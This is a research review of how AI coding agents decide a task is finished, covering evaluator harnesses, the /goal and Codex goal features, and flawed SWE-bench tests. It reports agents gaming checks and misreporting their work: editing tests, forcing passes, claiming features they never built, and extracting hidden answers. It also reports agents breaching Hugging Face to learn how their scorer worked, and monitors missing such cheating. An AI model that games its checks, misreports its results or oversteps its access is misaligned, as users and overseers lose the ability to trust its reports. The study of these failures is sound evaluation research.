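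The evaluator was a poor tester at first. It found real problems but rated them as minor and approved the work, so it produced false accepts even when it had detected the fault. The harness's designer read the evaluator's logs, looked for judgements that differed from their own, and rewrote its instructions over several rounds. The evaluator still missed some bugs in features that were harder to reach. Anthropic nevertheless found it far easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make a generator critical of its own work.

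### Nine dollars and two hundred

Anthropic separately asked a single agent and the full harness, both using Opus 4.5, to build a program that makes retro video games. *Generator-Evaluator Harness Design*, another summary, gives the times and costs.

| | Single agent | Full harness |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 20 minutes | 6 hours |
| Cost | $9 | $200 |
| Result | Characters appeared on screen but didn't respond to input | A playable game with rough physics and a wall too high to jump |

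The single agent handed over its application before it was finished. The application looked plausible, but it went wrong when somebody tried to play a game, and nothing on the screen showed where the fault was.

The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the evaluator. The harness also had a planner, which expanded the request to 16 features over ten sprints, and its run cost about 22 times as much as the single agent's. Anthropic reports one run of each kind, judged by the person who designed the harness. A fairer test would give the single agent $200 as well, or remove only the evaluator from the harness.

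Anthropic later simplified the harness for Claude Opus 4.6 by dropping the sprints and moving the evaluation to the end of the build. A run that produced a music studio in the browser took about four hours and cost $124. The evaluator first found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline. In its second round, it found that the record button switched on and off without recording anything. It couldn't hear the music, so it was less useful for judging how it sounded.

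Anthropic found that, with the newer model, the evaluator was unnecessary overhead on jobs the generator could do reliably alone, but still helped on parts of the build at the edge of the generator's ability. The company does not report a run of the music studio without an evaluator.

### The /goal command

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, now includes a simpler version of this separation. Anthropic's *Week 20 · May 11–15, 2026* (2026) announced a command, `/goal`, that keeps the agent working until a condition holds. In the documentation's example, the condition is that all tests in one folder pass and an automatic style check finds no problems.

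Setting the goal starts Claude's first turn of work immediately. When Claude ends a turn, the harness sends the goal's condition and the conversation so far to a smaller, faster model. Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* lists three verdicts this model can return: met, not yet met, and impossible. If the condition isn't yet met, Claude starts another turn, using that model's short explanation as guidance. Claude's own claim to have finished therefore doesn't end the job.

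The goal can also end or pause for reasons unrelated to the condition.

| Event | What happens to the goal |
|---|---|
| The judge decides that the condition is met | It clears, with a record that Claude achieved it |
| The judge decides that the condition is impossible | It clears, with a record of failure |
| The user clears it or starts a new conversation | It clears |
| An error needs the user's attention, such as an empty credit balance | It clears, with a warning |
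| Claude answers the judge for several turns without using a tool | It stays set, but control returns to the user |
| The session reaches a usage limit | It pauses |
| A temporary fault occurs, such as an overloaded server | Claude Code retries up to three times, then pauses it |

A user can set a budget by adding, for example, "or stop after 20 turns" to the condition. This reintroduces the ambiguity of Gym's old `done` flag, because none of the three verdicts means "out of time". A condition such as "the tests pass or 20 turns have gone by" is true after 20 turns, so Claude Code could record the goal as achieved while the tests are still failing.

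Since August 2026, Claude has also been able to propose the condition for finishing, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.227* (2026). The user can accept or decline the proposal, but a user who accepts without reading it lets the agent decide what counts as finished. Claude can set the goal directly if the user has already stated the outcome.

### What the judge can see

The judge has no tools, so it can't open a file or run a test. It has access only to what has appeared in the conversation. Anthropic advises users to write conditions that Claude's own output can show have been met, and to state how Claude should prove it.

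This is better than relying on Claude's word, because the conversation includes the output of the commands it ran. If Claude writes that the tests pass but never ran them, a careful judge can notice that the output is missing. But the judge can't tell when the output is misleading. Claude might run the tests, get a clean result and then edit another file, leaving a passing result in the conversation that no longer describes the current code. Or an earlier command might have changed a test so that it always passes. The documentation recommends adding constraints such as "no other test file is modified", but the judge can enforce this only if Claude prints a list of the files it changed.

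So the second model makes its own judgement, but it relies on evidence from Claude. The software that approved stops in HarnessVLN had the same weakness, because it relied on the robot's own images and records. The judge can also make the opposite mistake, a false reject, if Claude finishes the work but doesn't show the proof. Claude then gets another turn, in which it could change code that was already right.

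Claude Code also offers a *Stop hook*, a check that runs whenever Claude tries to stop. The hook can use a model, as `/goal` does, or run a script. A script can run the tests itself on the current files and prevent the agent from stopping if any fail. Given the same evidence, it returns the same result regardless of what was said in the conversation. However, the user must be able to express the finish condition as a program, and the tests may pass before the work is finished.

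### Codex decides for itself

OpenAI made a similar feature, previously experimental, generally available in its coding agent Codex on 21 May 2026, as gihyo.jp (2026) reported. According to OpenAI's *Prompting*, the goal text is both the starting instruction and the criterion Codex uses to decide whether the task is complete.

| | Who decides that the goal is finished | What the decision can draw on |
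|---|---|---|
| `/goal` in Claude Code | A second, smaller model | The conversation |
| Stop hook with a script | The user's script | Anything the script can read or run |
| Goal mode in Codex | The model doing the work | Anything the agent can read or run |

OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* describes instructions that require the model to do an audit before it marks a goal complete. The model has to compare the objective with evidence such as changed files, test results or benchmark output. If the goal is to bring a delay below 120 milliseconds without breaking any tests, the model can't mark it complete at 135 milliseconds, or at 110 with a failing test. If the benchmark won't run, Codex should report that instead of claiming success.

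In Codex, the working model can start a goal and mark it complete, but only the user or the system can pause it, clear it or stop it for exceeding its budget. When the budget runs out, Codex should summarise its progress and name the next step. OpenAI treats running out of budget as a separate state from completion, which avoids the ambiguity of a stopping condition such as "or stop after 20 turns".

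Sean Brownell, a director at the software company Sprinklr, told VentureBeat that the two laboratories had released the same command within days of each other but disagreed about "who gets to declare 'done.'" He favours separating the builder from the judge because he thinks a model is the worst judge of its own work. His argument leaves out an advantage of Codex, which can rerun a doubtful test, while Claude Code's judge can only ask for more evidence and wait. Neither company's documentation gives error rates for these decisions, so it isn't clear which design wrongly accepts more unfinished work.

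### Repairing what isn't broken

All these tools keep an agent working when it might stop too soon, but sometimes no work is needed. With `/goal`, Claude takes a turn before the judge checks anything, so it can change the code even if the condition already holds.

An old bug report may describe a bug that somebody has already fixed, perhaps while handling a duplicate report. To measure what agents do in this situation, researchers at ETH Zurich and the company LogicStar took 235 bug-fixing tasks from real software projects, applied the correct fix in each, and then gave agents the original bug reports. Agents could add tests or documentation, but any other change to the code counted as a failure. No model succeeded on significantly more than 50% of the tasks.

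In a widely repeated result, GPT-5.4 mini left the code alone in only 24% of cases, but in 77% when its instructions told it to check whether the bug still existed and to fix it only if it did. Doug Seven (2026), in *Coding Agents Aren't Broken. The Instructions Are*, took this as evidence that the model had the ability and that the wording of the request was the problem.

A fuller test by the same group found a much smaller improvement. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) used 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports from Python projects. It also tested agents on projects where a weaker model had left a faulty fix. The figures are the percentages of runs in which the agent left the code alone, which is right after a correct fix and wrong after a faulty one.

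| Instructions | Sonnet 4.6, correct fix | Sonnet 4.6, faulty fix | GPT-5.4 mini, correct fix | GPT-5.4 mini, faulty fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug report only | 65.0 | 70.7 | 60.5 | 77.3 |
| Edit the code to address the report | 56.5 | – | 36.5 | – |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5 | – | 47.5 | – |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it or report that it is gone | 80.5 | 81.3 | 88.5 | 93.6 |

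GPT-5.4 mini still improved by 28 points when it was allowed to do nothing, but it started from 60.5% rather than 24%. The earlier test included 135 tasks from newer and less familiar projects, which may explain part of the difference. In a smaller test of the same kind, reported in *Confident and Wrong* (2026), every model edited correct code in 60 to 90% of runs.

The last two instructions differ mainly in whether they name "no change" as an acceptable result. Sonnet 4.6 noticed that the bug was gone about equally often under both, in 79.5% and 81.0% of runs, but left the code alone in 65.5% and 80.5%. The agent sometimes recognised that the goal was already reached and carried on anyway. Another language model assigned these labels from the logs and made some mistakes. More reasoning didn't help much either, as GPT-5.4 mini scored 61.5% at the lowest setting and 65.8% at the highest, a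 difference smaller than the margin of error.

Gloaguen and colleagues suspect that training is the cause. Most of the tasks used for reinforcement learning require a code change, so an agent is rewarded for producing patches and seldom or never for concluding that none is needed. The researchers didn't test this explanation, but it fits the results.

The results for faulty fixes are a problem for Seven's argument, because permission to do nothing also made both models more likely to leave broken code alone. GPT-5.4 mini did so in 93.6% of runs. In every pairing in the table, the agents left faulty fixes alone at least as often as correct ones. The faulty fixes came from a different and harder set of tasks, which a weaker model had already failed. Still, the instruction seems to have made the agents more willing to stop without making them better at telling whether the work was finished.

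Agents make far fewer unnecessary changes when there is a real bug to fix. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) of Microsoft examined 7,660 successful runs by 18 models. They undid each block of changes separately and reran the tests to see whether the fix still worked. On SWE-bench Verified, the typical agent changed 2.33 times as many lines as the human developer, but most of the extra edits were tests and documentation. On average, 11% of an agent's blocks of code were unnecessary by this measure, compared with about 14% of a developer's. A second measure, which also used the developer's fix as a reference, gave agents the higher share. Stopping the agents earlier wouldn't have helped much, because they wrote 83% of the unnecessary code while making the fix.

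## Software tests as the definition of done

Like Goel and colleagues, most people who work on coding agents rely on a project's tests to reward agents in training, to score them or to decide when they should stop.

A test runs part of a program and compares the result with the one the test's author expected. Passing shows only that the program gave the expected results on the inputs tested. Suppose a developer wants a function that sorts a list and writes two tests, one with the list 3, 1, 2 and one with an empty list. A function that does no sorting can pass both by returning 1, 2, 3 for the first list and an empty list for anything else. A correct function also fails if the tests call it `sort_list` but the agent named it `sorted_copy`.

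### A library that nothing used

*Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) gave coding agents a task with unusually good tests. The agents had to rebuild a Microsoft table component, used in Office 365 and Teams, as a library of parts that other developers could reuse. The original was written for React, a framework for building web pages, and the new version had to work in Angular, another framework. The original code was the specification, so the agents didn't have to interpret a vague description. A suite of 222 tests operated the table in a browser, and the original passed all of them. The agents were GitHub's Copilot CLI running either Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5.

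No agent could read the tests' code. In six of the 18 runs, the agent couldn't run the tests either. In another six, it could run them and see the names of the failing tests, but its instructions called the tests "a development aid, not as the goal". In the last six, the instructions left out that warning and told the agent to exit when the tests passed and it had covered what the task required. In every run, the agent decided when it was done.

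A table appears on screen only when a page uses it, so the tests ran against a demo page. An agent could put the sorting code in the library and have the demo call it, or write it directly into the demo. Both versions pass the tests, but only the first gives other developers code they can reuse. Ma and colleagues therefore inspected four parts of each library: selecting rows, sorting, resizing columns and moving around with the keyboard. In the table below, a part counts as faulty if the library lacked working code for it or the demo never used that code.

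| Could the agent run the tests? | Model | Tests passed, of 222 | Faulty parts, of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Claude | 177, 165, 189 | 0, 0, 0 |
| No | GPT | 148, 166, 173 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Yes, with the warning | Claude | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Yes, with the warning | GPT | 221, 222, 161 | 3, 3, 0 |
| Yes, without the warning | Claude | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 1, 3 |
| Yes, without the warning | GPT | 222, 221, 221 | 3, 4, 3 |

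The GPT run that passed 161 tests built a library in about nine minutes and stopped without ever running the suite. The other 11 runs with access to the tests all scored 221 or 222, but seven of them had at least one faulty part. One GPT agent put everything in a single file of 1,758 lines, with no library, and its final message still listed sorting, selection and resizing among the things it had built.

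To confirm that the demos did not depend on the unused code, Ma and colleagues replaced it with code that does nothing. They replaced all 12 parts that a library contained but its demo did not use, and no test result changed. When they did the same to the resizing code in a Claude run whose demo did use the library, 12 of the 29 resizing tests failed.

Agents without the test suite stopped too early, with 33 to 74 behaviours missing. They had written their own unit tests, but these didn't cover clicking and dragging. One Claude agent considered checking its work in a browser, decided that its unit tests covered the logic, and missed 33 behaviours. Access to the test suite fixed this, but Claude's runs took 65 to 221 minutes instead of 17 to 27, and Claude called the suite 35 to 114 times per run.

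Ma and colleagues don't call this reward hacking, because a correct library would pass every test and the agents exploited no bug. None of the tests was faulty, but the suite tested the table's behavior without checking where the code was.

The study covers one task and two agents, with three runs in each condition. The comparison with the first two rows is also a little unfair. Those agents supplied no demo that the tests could use, so the researchers wrote one for each library and made it call the library. One of the Claude libraries had no code for arrow-key navigation, yet its row lists no faulty parts. The 11 runs in which agents built their own demos don't have this problem, and they show that an agent can score 222 with either a working library or a mostly useless one.

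### What maintainers sent back

On an open-source project, a maintainer decides whether a change is finished. SWE-bench Verified, the collection of 500 bug reports mentioned earlier, uses two sets of tests instead. One set fails before a correct fix and passes after it. The other must pass both before and after, to check that the fix broke nothing.

METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, asked four maintainers of the scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest projects to review 296 patches that agents had written for 95 of the tasks. The patches came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers worked on GitHub as they normally would, without knowing who had written each patch, and either accepted it or asked for changes. METR told them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents.

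The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, all already merged, and accepted only 68%. METR treats this as the level of noise in the reviews and divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% acceptance scores 50%. After that adjustment, the models' maintainer scores averaged 24 percentage points below their test scores, and roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

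Some rejected patches worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere or didn't fix the reported problem, even though they had passed the tests written for it. The mix of problems varied by model. Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Claude models.

Whether a correct but ugly patch is "finished" is partly a matter of taste. METR doesn't claim agents are incapable of satisfying maintainers. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after review, and METR expects better prompting would remove many of the complaints. But a harness that stops the agent as soon as the tests pass also delivers an unreviewed first attempt.

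METR usually summarises a model's ability by its *time horizon*, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes successfully 50% of the time. This figure changes greatly with the choice of judge.

| Model | Time horizon judged by tests | Time horizon judged by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
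| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

Sonnet 4.5's horizon falls to about a sixth even though it loses only half of its accepted patches, because success declines slowly as tasks get longer. Suppose that each doubling of a task's length cuts the odds of success by a third. If a model passes the tests on half of its 50-minute tasks but satisfies maintainers on about 26% of them, its horizon drops from 50 minutes to 8.

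The exact horizons are uncertain because SWE-bench gives task lengths only in broad bands and most of the tasks are short, so METR had to extrapolate. METR considers the large gap robust but draws no conclusion about whether it is growing. The result agrees with a smaller study from August 2025, in which METR's own staff reviewed one model's work on 18 tasks. Human solutions to those tasks averaged over 500 lines, compared with about 17 in the later study.

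### Tests that reject correct code

METR also showed its maintainers 31 patches that had failed the tests, and found a valid patch for only one of 27 tasks. That suggests false rejects are rare, but the patches weren't a random sample. OpenAI got a very different result when it looked at tasks that a good model keeps failing, where false rejects should be most common.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests were too narrow because they required a detail that wasn't in the bug report. In one task, for example, a diagram tool has to be changed to read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`,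 but the description doesn't include that name, so a working fix that uses another name fails before any test can run.

In another 18.8%, the tests checked for work that nobody had requested. For example, one bug report describes a single missing root in a mathematical function, but the tests cover three bugs that the human developer had fixed in that function at once. Models often fixed the reported bug but failed the tests.

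The faulty tasks in this audit come to about 82, or 16% of the full 500, even if every task that OpenAI didn't examine is sound. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, put the error rate at only 5 to 10%, partly because maintainers had merged the fix behind every task. However, maintainers can approve and merge a fix without checking that its tests would accept somebody else's solution.

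A faulty test can also reward a model for remembering details of the software instead of solving the task as described. GPT-5.2 solved 31 of the tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't clearly specify, and the model's reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software added this parameter. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could also reproduce some of the original fixes. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro.

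About five months later, in July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew that recommendation because it estimated that around 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks were broken too. An automatic filter had flagged 286 tasks. AI agents reviewed them and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 of them broken. A separate group of engineers, five to each task, judged 249 broken.

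The second audit also found tests so lenient that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%. The first audit was unlikely to find many such tests because it started from tasks that a model kept failing. The best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model scoring 80.3% must have passed at least 75 of the broken ones, through lenient tests, lucky guesses or knowledge of the original fix.

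### Tests that no correct program can pass

When a test is wrong, an agent has to choose between passing it and following its instructions. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) deliberately creates this conflict by having a language model alter the tests for tasks from SWE-bench Verified and from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming puzzles. In the "one-off" version, a test that should expect the answer 2 might expect 3. In the "conflicting" version, a second test contradicts the first, so the same input has to give both 2 and 3. No program can follow the specification and pass, so the pass rate directly measures cheating.

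The instructions told the agents to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. GPT-5 still passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks. On the conflicting tasks, GPT-5 passed 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50%, and OpenAI's o3 passed 49%. The models passed a much smaller share of the puzzles, which involve a single file, and GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of the one-off version.

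The Claude models mostly cheated by editing the tests, while OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods. GPT-5 wrote a value that counts as equal to any text to pass a test that required one error code to equal two different words. Claude 3.7 Sonnet once added a counter so that a function gave a different answer the second time the test called it. Code like this is worse than unfinished work, because someone has to find it and remove it.

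GPT-5 cheated on 92% of the conflicting puzzles when the instructions said only to implement the function, pass all the tests and not modify them, compared with 1% under the strict instructions. Wording mattered less on SWE-bench, where looser instructions raised GPT-5's rate from 54% to 66%. Zhong and colleagues also let agents end the run by requesting human help. This lowered GPT-5's rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Opus 4.1. Permission to change nothing had similarly helped GPT-5.4 mini on tasks where the bug was already fixed.

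Newer models still cheat on tasks like these. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave each model 120 attempts at impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.6 cheated in 86% of them, although it had never endorsed a shortcut in a separate questionnaire about 200 dilemmas. Across three models, only 27% of the 264 attempts that involved cheating ended with a clear explanation of the conflict to the user. The study points out that an agent that cheats and then reports "all tests pass" is telling the truth in a narrow sense. Comparing that report with the test results would not expose the cheating.

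Cheating rates differ a lot between developers and tests. According to *Reward Hacking*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's own results, Claude Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of a set of impossible coding problems, and on 20.0% when told not to. The older Claude Opus 4.6 cheated on 45.0% and 37.5%, respectively.

*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) excluded 54 of ImpossibleBench's 348 one-off SWE-bench tasks and 66 of its 348 conflicting ones because their altered test files were broken. Some wouldn't compile, for instance. Zhong and colleagues had checked each altered test by confirming that the correct fix failed it, but every program fails a test file that doesn't compile, so this check didn't catch the broken files. These files probably make cheating look slightly rarer than it is, because an agent can't pass the affected tasks without also repairing the test file.

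### Eleven hours or more than 270

In ordinary evaluations, nobody knows in advance which passes are dishonest, and the score depends on how the evaluator treats the suspicious ones. METR (2026) faced this problem in June when it tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

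| How METR counts the cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the range that METR considers reliable |

All three values come from the same attempts. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure is right if the question is whether the model did the job, but it may understate what the model could do, because a model that takes a shortcut might also have managed without it. Counting the attempt as a success may overstate what the model could do. Discarding cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the longest and most informative tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

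METR doesn't regard any of the three as a robust measurement. From other benchmarks and the long-term trend, it believes that the model isn't significantly beyond the state of the art, which makes 270 hours hard to believe. (OpenAI had the right to approve METR's post before publication, but METR reports that it didn't change any conclusions as a result.)

An agent's efforts to learn how it is scored can also have effects outside the evaluation. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR concluded in August that they had done so mainly to learn how their scorer worked.

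### What better checks cost

The simplest defence is to hide the tests. When Zhong and colleagues did so, cheating on the impossible SWE-bench tasks fell to nearly zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the original tasks. Tests contain information that an honest agent needs. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) compared agents that could see the tests from earlier requests on a project with agents that couldn't. Seeing the tests helped agents avoid breaking working features. It also showed them names and conventions that later requests relied on, such as `get_annotation`, which agents without the tests had to guess. In ImpossibleBench, making the tests read-only stopped agents from changing them and restored most of the honest performance, but agents could still cheat in other ways.

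Hidden tests are also hard to use as a stopping rule. If the harness runs them only after the agent has finished, the agent can't use them to find out that it has stopped too soon. If the harness reports the results and lets the agent try again, the agent learns something about the tests each time. In ImpossibleBench, allowing several submissions raised the average pass rate on the original SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, and raised cheating on the conflicting tasks from 33% to 38%. Ma and colleagues' agents never saw any test code, but the names of the failures were enough for them to build a demo that passed.

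Broader tests make it harder for an agent to pass without finishing the job. *SpecBench* (2026) gives agents visible tests that check each feature separately, then scores them on hidden tests that combine the features as a user would. Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones, and the gap grew by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size. *SpecBench* treats the whole gap as reward hacking, although some of it may come from honest mistakes in fitting the parts together. Either way, an agent that stopped once it passed the visible tests would have stopped too early, and by a larger margin on larger jobs.

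But every added test is another chance to reject good work, as the tests that were "too wide" did. Careful review doesn't reliably prevent this. OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 candidate tasks to produce the 500 in SWE-bench Verified, and its later audit still found at least 82 faulty ones. Developers can also, with less work, check that the tests depend on what the user asked for, as Ma and colleagues did by disabling parts of the library. If a developer disables the sorting code and every sorting test still passes, the tests don't depend on that code. The developer needs to know which part to disable but doesn't need to write any new tests.

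A designer can also block known shortcuts. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, reports that Claude Opus 4.8's pass rate on its tests fell from 91.2% to 82.0% under a stricter harness. Cursor doesn't trust its own model's standard score on SWE-bench Pro either, because that score reflected both coding ability and access to known fixes. Blocking shortcuts can work, as in *SWE-Marathon* (2026), where attempted shortcuts used 5% to 45% as many tokens as honest attempts but earned no reward.

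Other models can look for cheating that gets past the tests, at much lower cost than people, but they miss a lot of it. The monitors that Zhong and colleagues tried caught 86 to 89% of the cheating on puzzles, but only 42 to 65% on SWE-bench. One monitor cleared wrong behaviour that an agent had justified as preserving "backward compatibility". *ProgramBench* (2026), in which models rebuild whole programs, used a panel of nine model judges. When the models being tested had internet access, a majority of the judges flagged cheating in 20 to 36% of tasks for the three stronger models, mostly for looking up the original source code. But the judges disagreed with one another on 40 to 57% of tasks, so a different panel might have flagged a quite different set of tasks.

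Human reviewers find faults that no test covers, including bad style and misplaced code. But review is slow and expensive, and agents can now produce code faster than developers can read it. Reviewers also make both kinds of error. METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the human patches that their own projects had once merged, so an agent required to keep working until a maintainer approved would often be revising work that was already good enough.

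## Two designs that take the stopping decision away from the agent

Better tests don't help if an agent can stop without passing them, and most software for building agents allows this. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) surveyed 17 agent frameworks and found that 13 normally end a run on a signal from the model, such as a keyword or a call to a "final answer" tool. In three others, the surrounding software determines when to stop, and the last framework's documentation doesn't make clear which method it uses. The survey lists turn limits separately, as a "backstop, not evidence of task completion".

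Asking another model to approve the decision to stop may not help much. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) examined 540 runs of customer-service agents and found 60 in which the agent committed itself prematurely, 58 of them in airline tasks. People confirmed 11 such cases, and judges of the GPT-4.1 class passed between 9 and 11 of them.

Two designs from 2026 let an agent propose stopping but leave the decision to an ordinary program. One program compares the agent's answer with a record of its tool calls, and the other inspects the files the agent leaves behind. The evidence for each design comes from a preprint by its designers, who also built the tests.

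### An answer with receipts

Jason Liu's *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) introduces Evidence-Carrying Termination (ECT), a design with three parts: a contract that lists what a finished answer must contain, a ledger that records the results of the agent's tool calls, and a certificate in which the agent links its answer to the ledger.

Suppose a user asks how much a shop in Leeds refunded in March. The designer's contract requires one number, which the agent may produce only by adding two Leeds records, one for each half of March. The agent can't change the contract during the run. It finds refunds of £40 for the first half and £85 for the second. A piece of trusted software, the *adapter*, turns each result into a *receipt*, which records the tool call, the value returned, whether the call succeeded, and the place and dates it covers.

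To finish, the agent submits a certificate with this claim:

| Slot | Value | Evidence | Transform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total refunds | 125 | Receipts 1 and 2 | Sum |

The certificate also includes *digests* of the task description and the ledger. A digest is a short code computed from some data, which changes if anybody alters the data. The verifier then checks the claim in this order:

| Check | What it requires here | A mistake it would catch |
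|---|---|---|
| Binding | The certificate matches this task and this ledger | The agent reuses a certificate from an earlier run |
| Coverage | The certificate includes the total | The agent says "done" and gives no total |
| Evidence | Both receipts exist and record successful calls | The agent cites a receipt 3, which doesn't exist |
| Scope | There are two receipts, for Leeds and for March | One receipt is for York, or for April |
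| Transform | The contract allows adding | The agent takes an average |
| Replay | 40 + 85 gives 125 | The agent writes 135 |

If every check passes, the run ends as complete. If any check fails, the verifier returns "continue" with a code for the reason, so the agent can look up the right month or correct its sum. The verifier also returns "continue" if it has an internal error, so crashing it doesn't end the run. The decision doesn't involve a language model, and the same contract, ledger and certificate always produce the same verdict.

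Liu cites earlier work on certificates for agents, including *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026), which also applies them to single actions. In that paper's example, an agent has to delete old drafts from a user's notes, and the software blocks two deletions because the files belong to someone else. Liu applies the same kind of check to the claim that the job is finished.

### Faults made to order

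Liu first tested ECT on fixed cases, without running an agent. He generated 48 tasks using small invented databases. The tasks included looking up a value, adding several values, comparing two dates, and recognising missing data. Each task had one sound version and eight faulty ones, with faults such as a missing claim, a receipt for the wrong date, a value changed after retrieval, and a tool error inside a response marked as successful. He held back 36 tasks for the final test, which gave 36 sound cases and 288 faulty ones.

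| What decides whether the run is complete | Faulty cases completed, of 288 | Sound cases refused, of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's completion claim | 252 | 0 |
| The agent's check of its own work | 252 | 0 |
| An existing critic program | 252 | 0 |
| A language-model critic with the full record | 56 | 18 |
| A rule that knows the right answers | 144 | 0 |
| ECT | 0 | 0 |

The agent's check of its own work was no better than its bare claim to have finished. The critic program did equally badly, but it resolved all these cases through built-in shortcuts without consulting a model, so it was easy for ECT to beat. The language-model critic caught most of the faults but also rejected half of the sound cases. It ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a stronger model might do better.

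A rule given the right answers still completed half of the faulty cases, presumably because the answer was right and only the evidence was faulty. Someone who wants only the refund total might not mind if the agent cites the wrong receipt for the correct number. In this test, though, "unsafe" means that the certificate lacks proper support, which is what ECT checks.

Liu acknowledges that he chose the faults to match the verifier's requirements and that this favours ECT. When he removed the replay check, all 36 altered values passed, so the zero result depends on having a check for each planted fault. The test shows that the program works as designed, but not how it would handle a mistake its designer hadn't thought of, or how often real agents make these kinds of mistakes.

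### The live test

Liu then ran agents on 24 new tasks, starting each task once with all the evidence the agent needed and once with some evidence missing but still obtainable. The agent could make up to four decisions and three further tool calls. Liu compared ECT with the language-model critic and with the critic program's full controller, which can try once to recover when the agent is stuck.

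The main results leave out two tasks that addressed a different question. Each method ran three times from each starting point, for a total of 66 runs that started ready to finish and 66 that started incomplete.

| | Ended too early, of 66 incomplete starts | Completed with support, of all 132 | Refused when ready, of 66 | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | 40 | 92 | 0 | 1.09 |
| Language-model critic | 18 | 64 | 21 | 2.34 |
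| ECT | 0 | 97 | 0 | 1.99 |

ECT completed only five more runs than the controller. Neither refused a run that was ready, so each presumably completed all 66 of those. That leaves the controller with 26 supported completions and 40 premature endings among the runs that started incomplete. ECT had 31 supported completions and 35 runs that never finished but weren't reported as complete. Most of the improvement therefore came from no longer labeling unfinished work "complete". A user who knows a run is unfinished can grant it a larger budget or do the job by hand.

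ECT used an average of 0.90 more turns, 4,653 more tokens and 2.3 more seconds per run than the controller, for an extra cost of about a quarter of a cent. These were tiny jobs, and the extra cost could be quite different for an afternoon's work.

This test also used invented data and only one model. On the three kinds of fault that weren't in the earlier test, ECT ended too early in 0 of 18 runs and the controller in 6 of 18. Nobody outside the project has reported repeating the work. The released records don't include the text the agents proposed, so other researchers can count the outcomes again but can't rescore the original certificates.

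### A true record of a false answer

If the shop's database is missing a refund of £30, both receipts are genuine and the sum is correct, so ECT certifies £125 when the shop refunded £155. ECT would also certify a wrong total if the contract forgot to ask for cash refunds, or if the adapter labelled York's records as Leeds. A digest can reveal later changes to the ledger, but not errors that were there from the start. Liu says that a certificate shows that the recorded evidence supports the answer, not that the answer is true.

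Physical devices widen this gap. *ADF-EA* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system from Huawei, points out that a device can acknowledge a command that had no effect, and that a command can time out even though it worked. A state can also change after a successful check. In the paper's example, a robot opens a cabinet, confirms that it is open, and then finds it closed again before putting anything inside. A ledger of tool results could still hold a valid receipt from the check that found the cabinet open.

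Li and colleagues therefore record both whether the robot has ever opened the cabinet and whether the cabinet is open now. If the cabinet has closed, the robot may open it again. If the robot has tried to put the object inside but can't see the result, it must look before trying again, because it could otherwise do the same work twice. They tested this only in simulation.

### A worker, a gate and a budget

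*Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a design that inspects what the agent produced and ignores the agent's account of its work. A bounded loop consists of a *worker* (the agent), a *gate* (the paper's term for a completion check) and a budget. The worker changes some files, and the gate reads them. If the files pass, the loop ends as done. Otherwise the worker tries again, and the loop halts if the budget runs out before the files pass.

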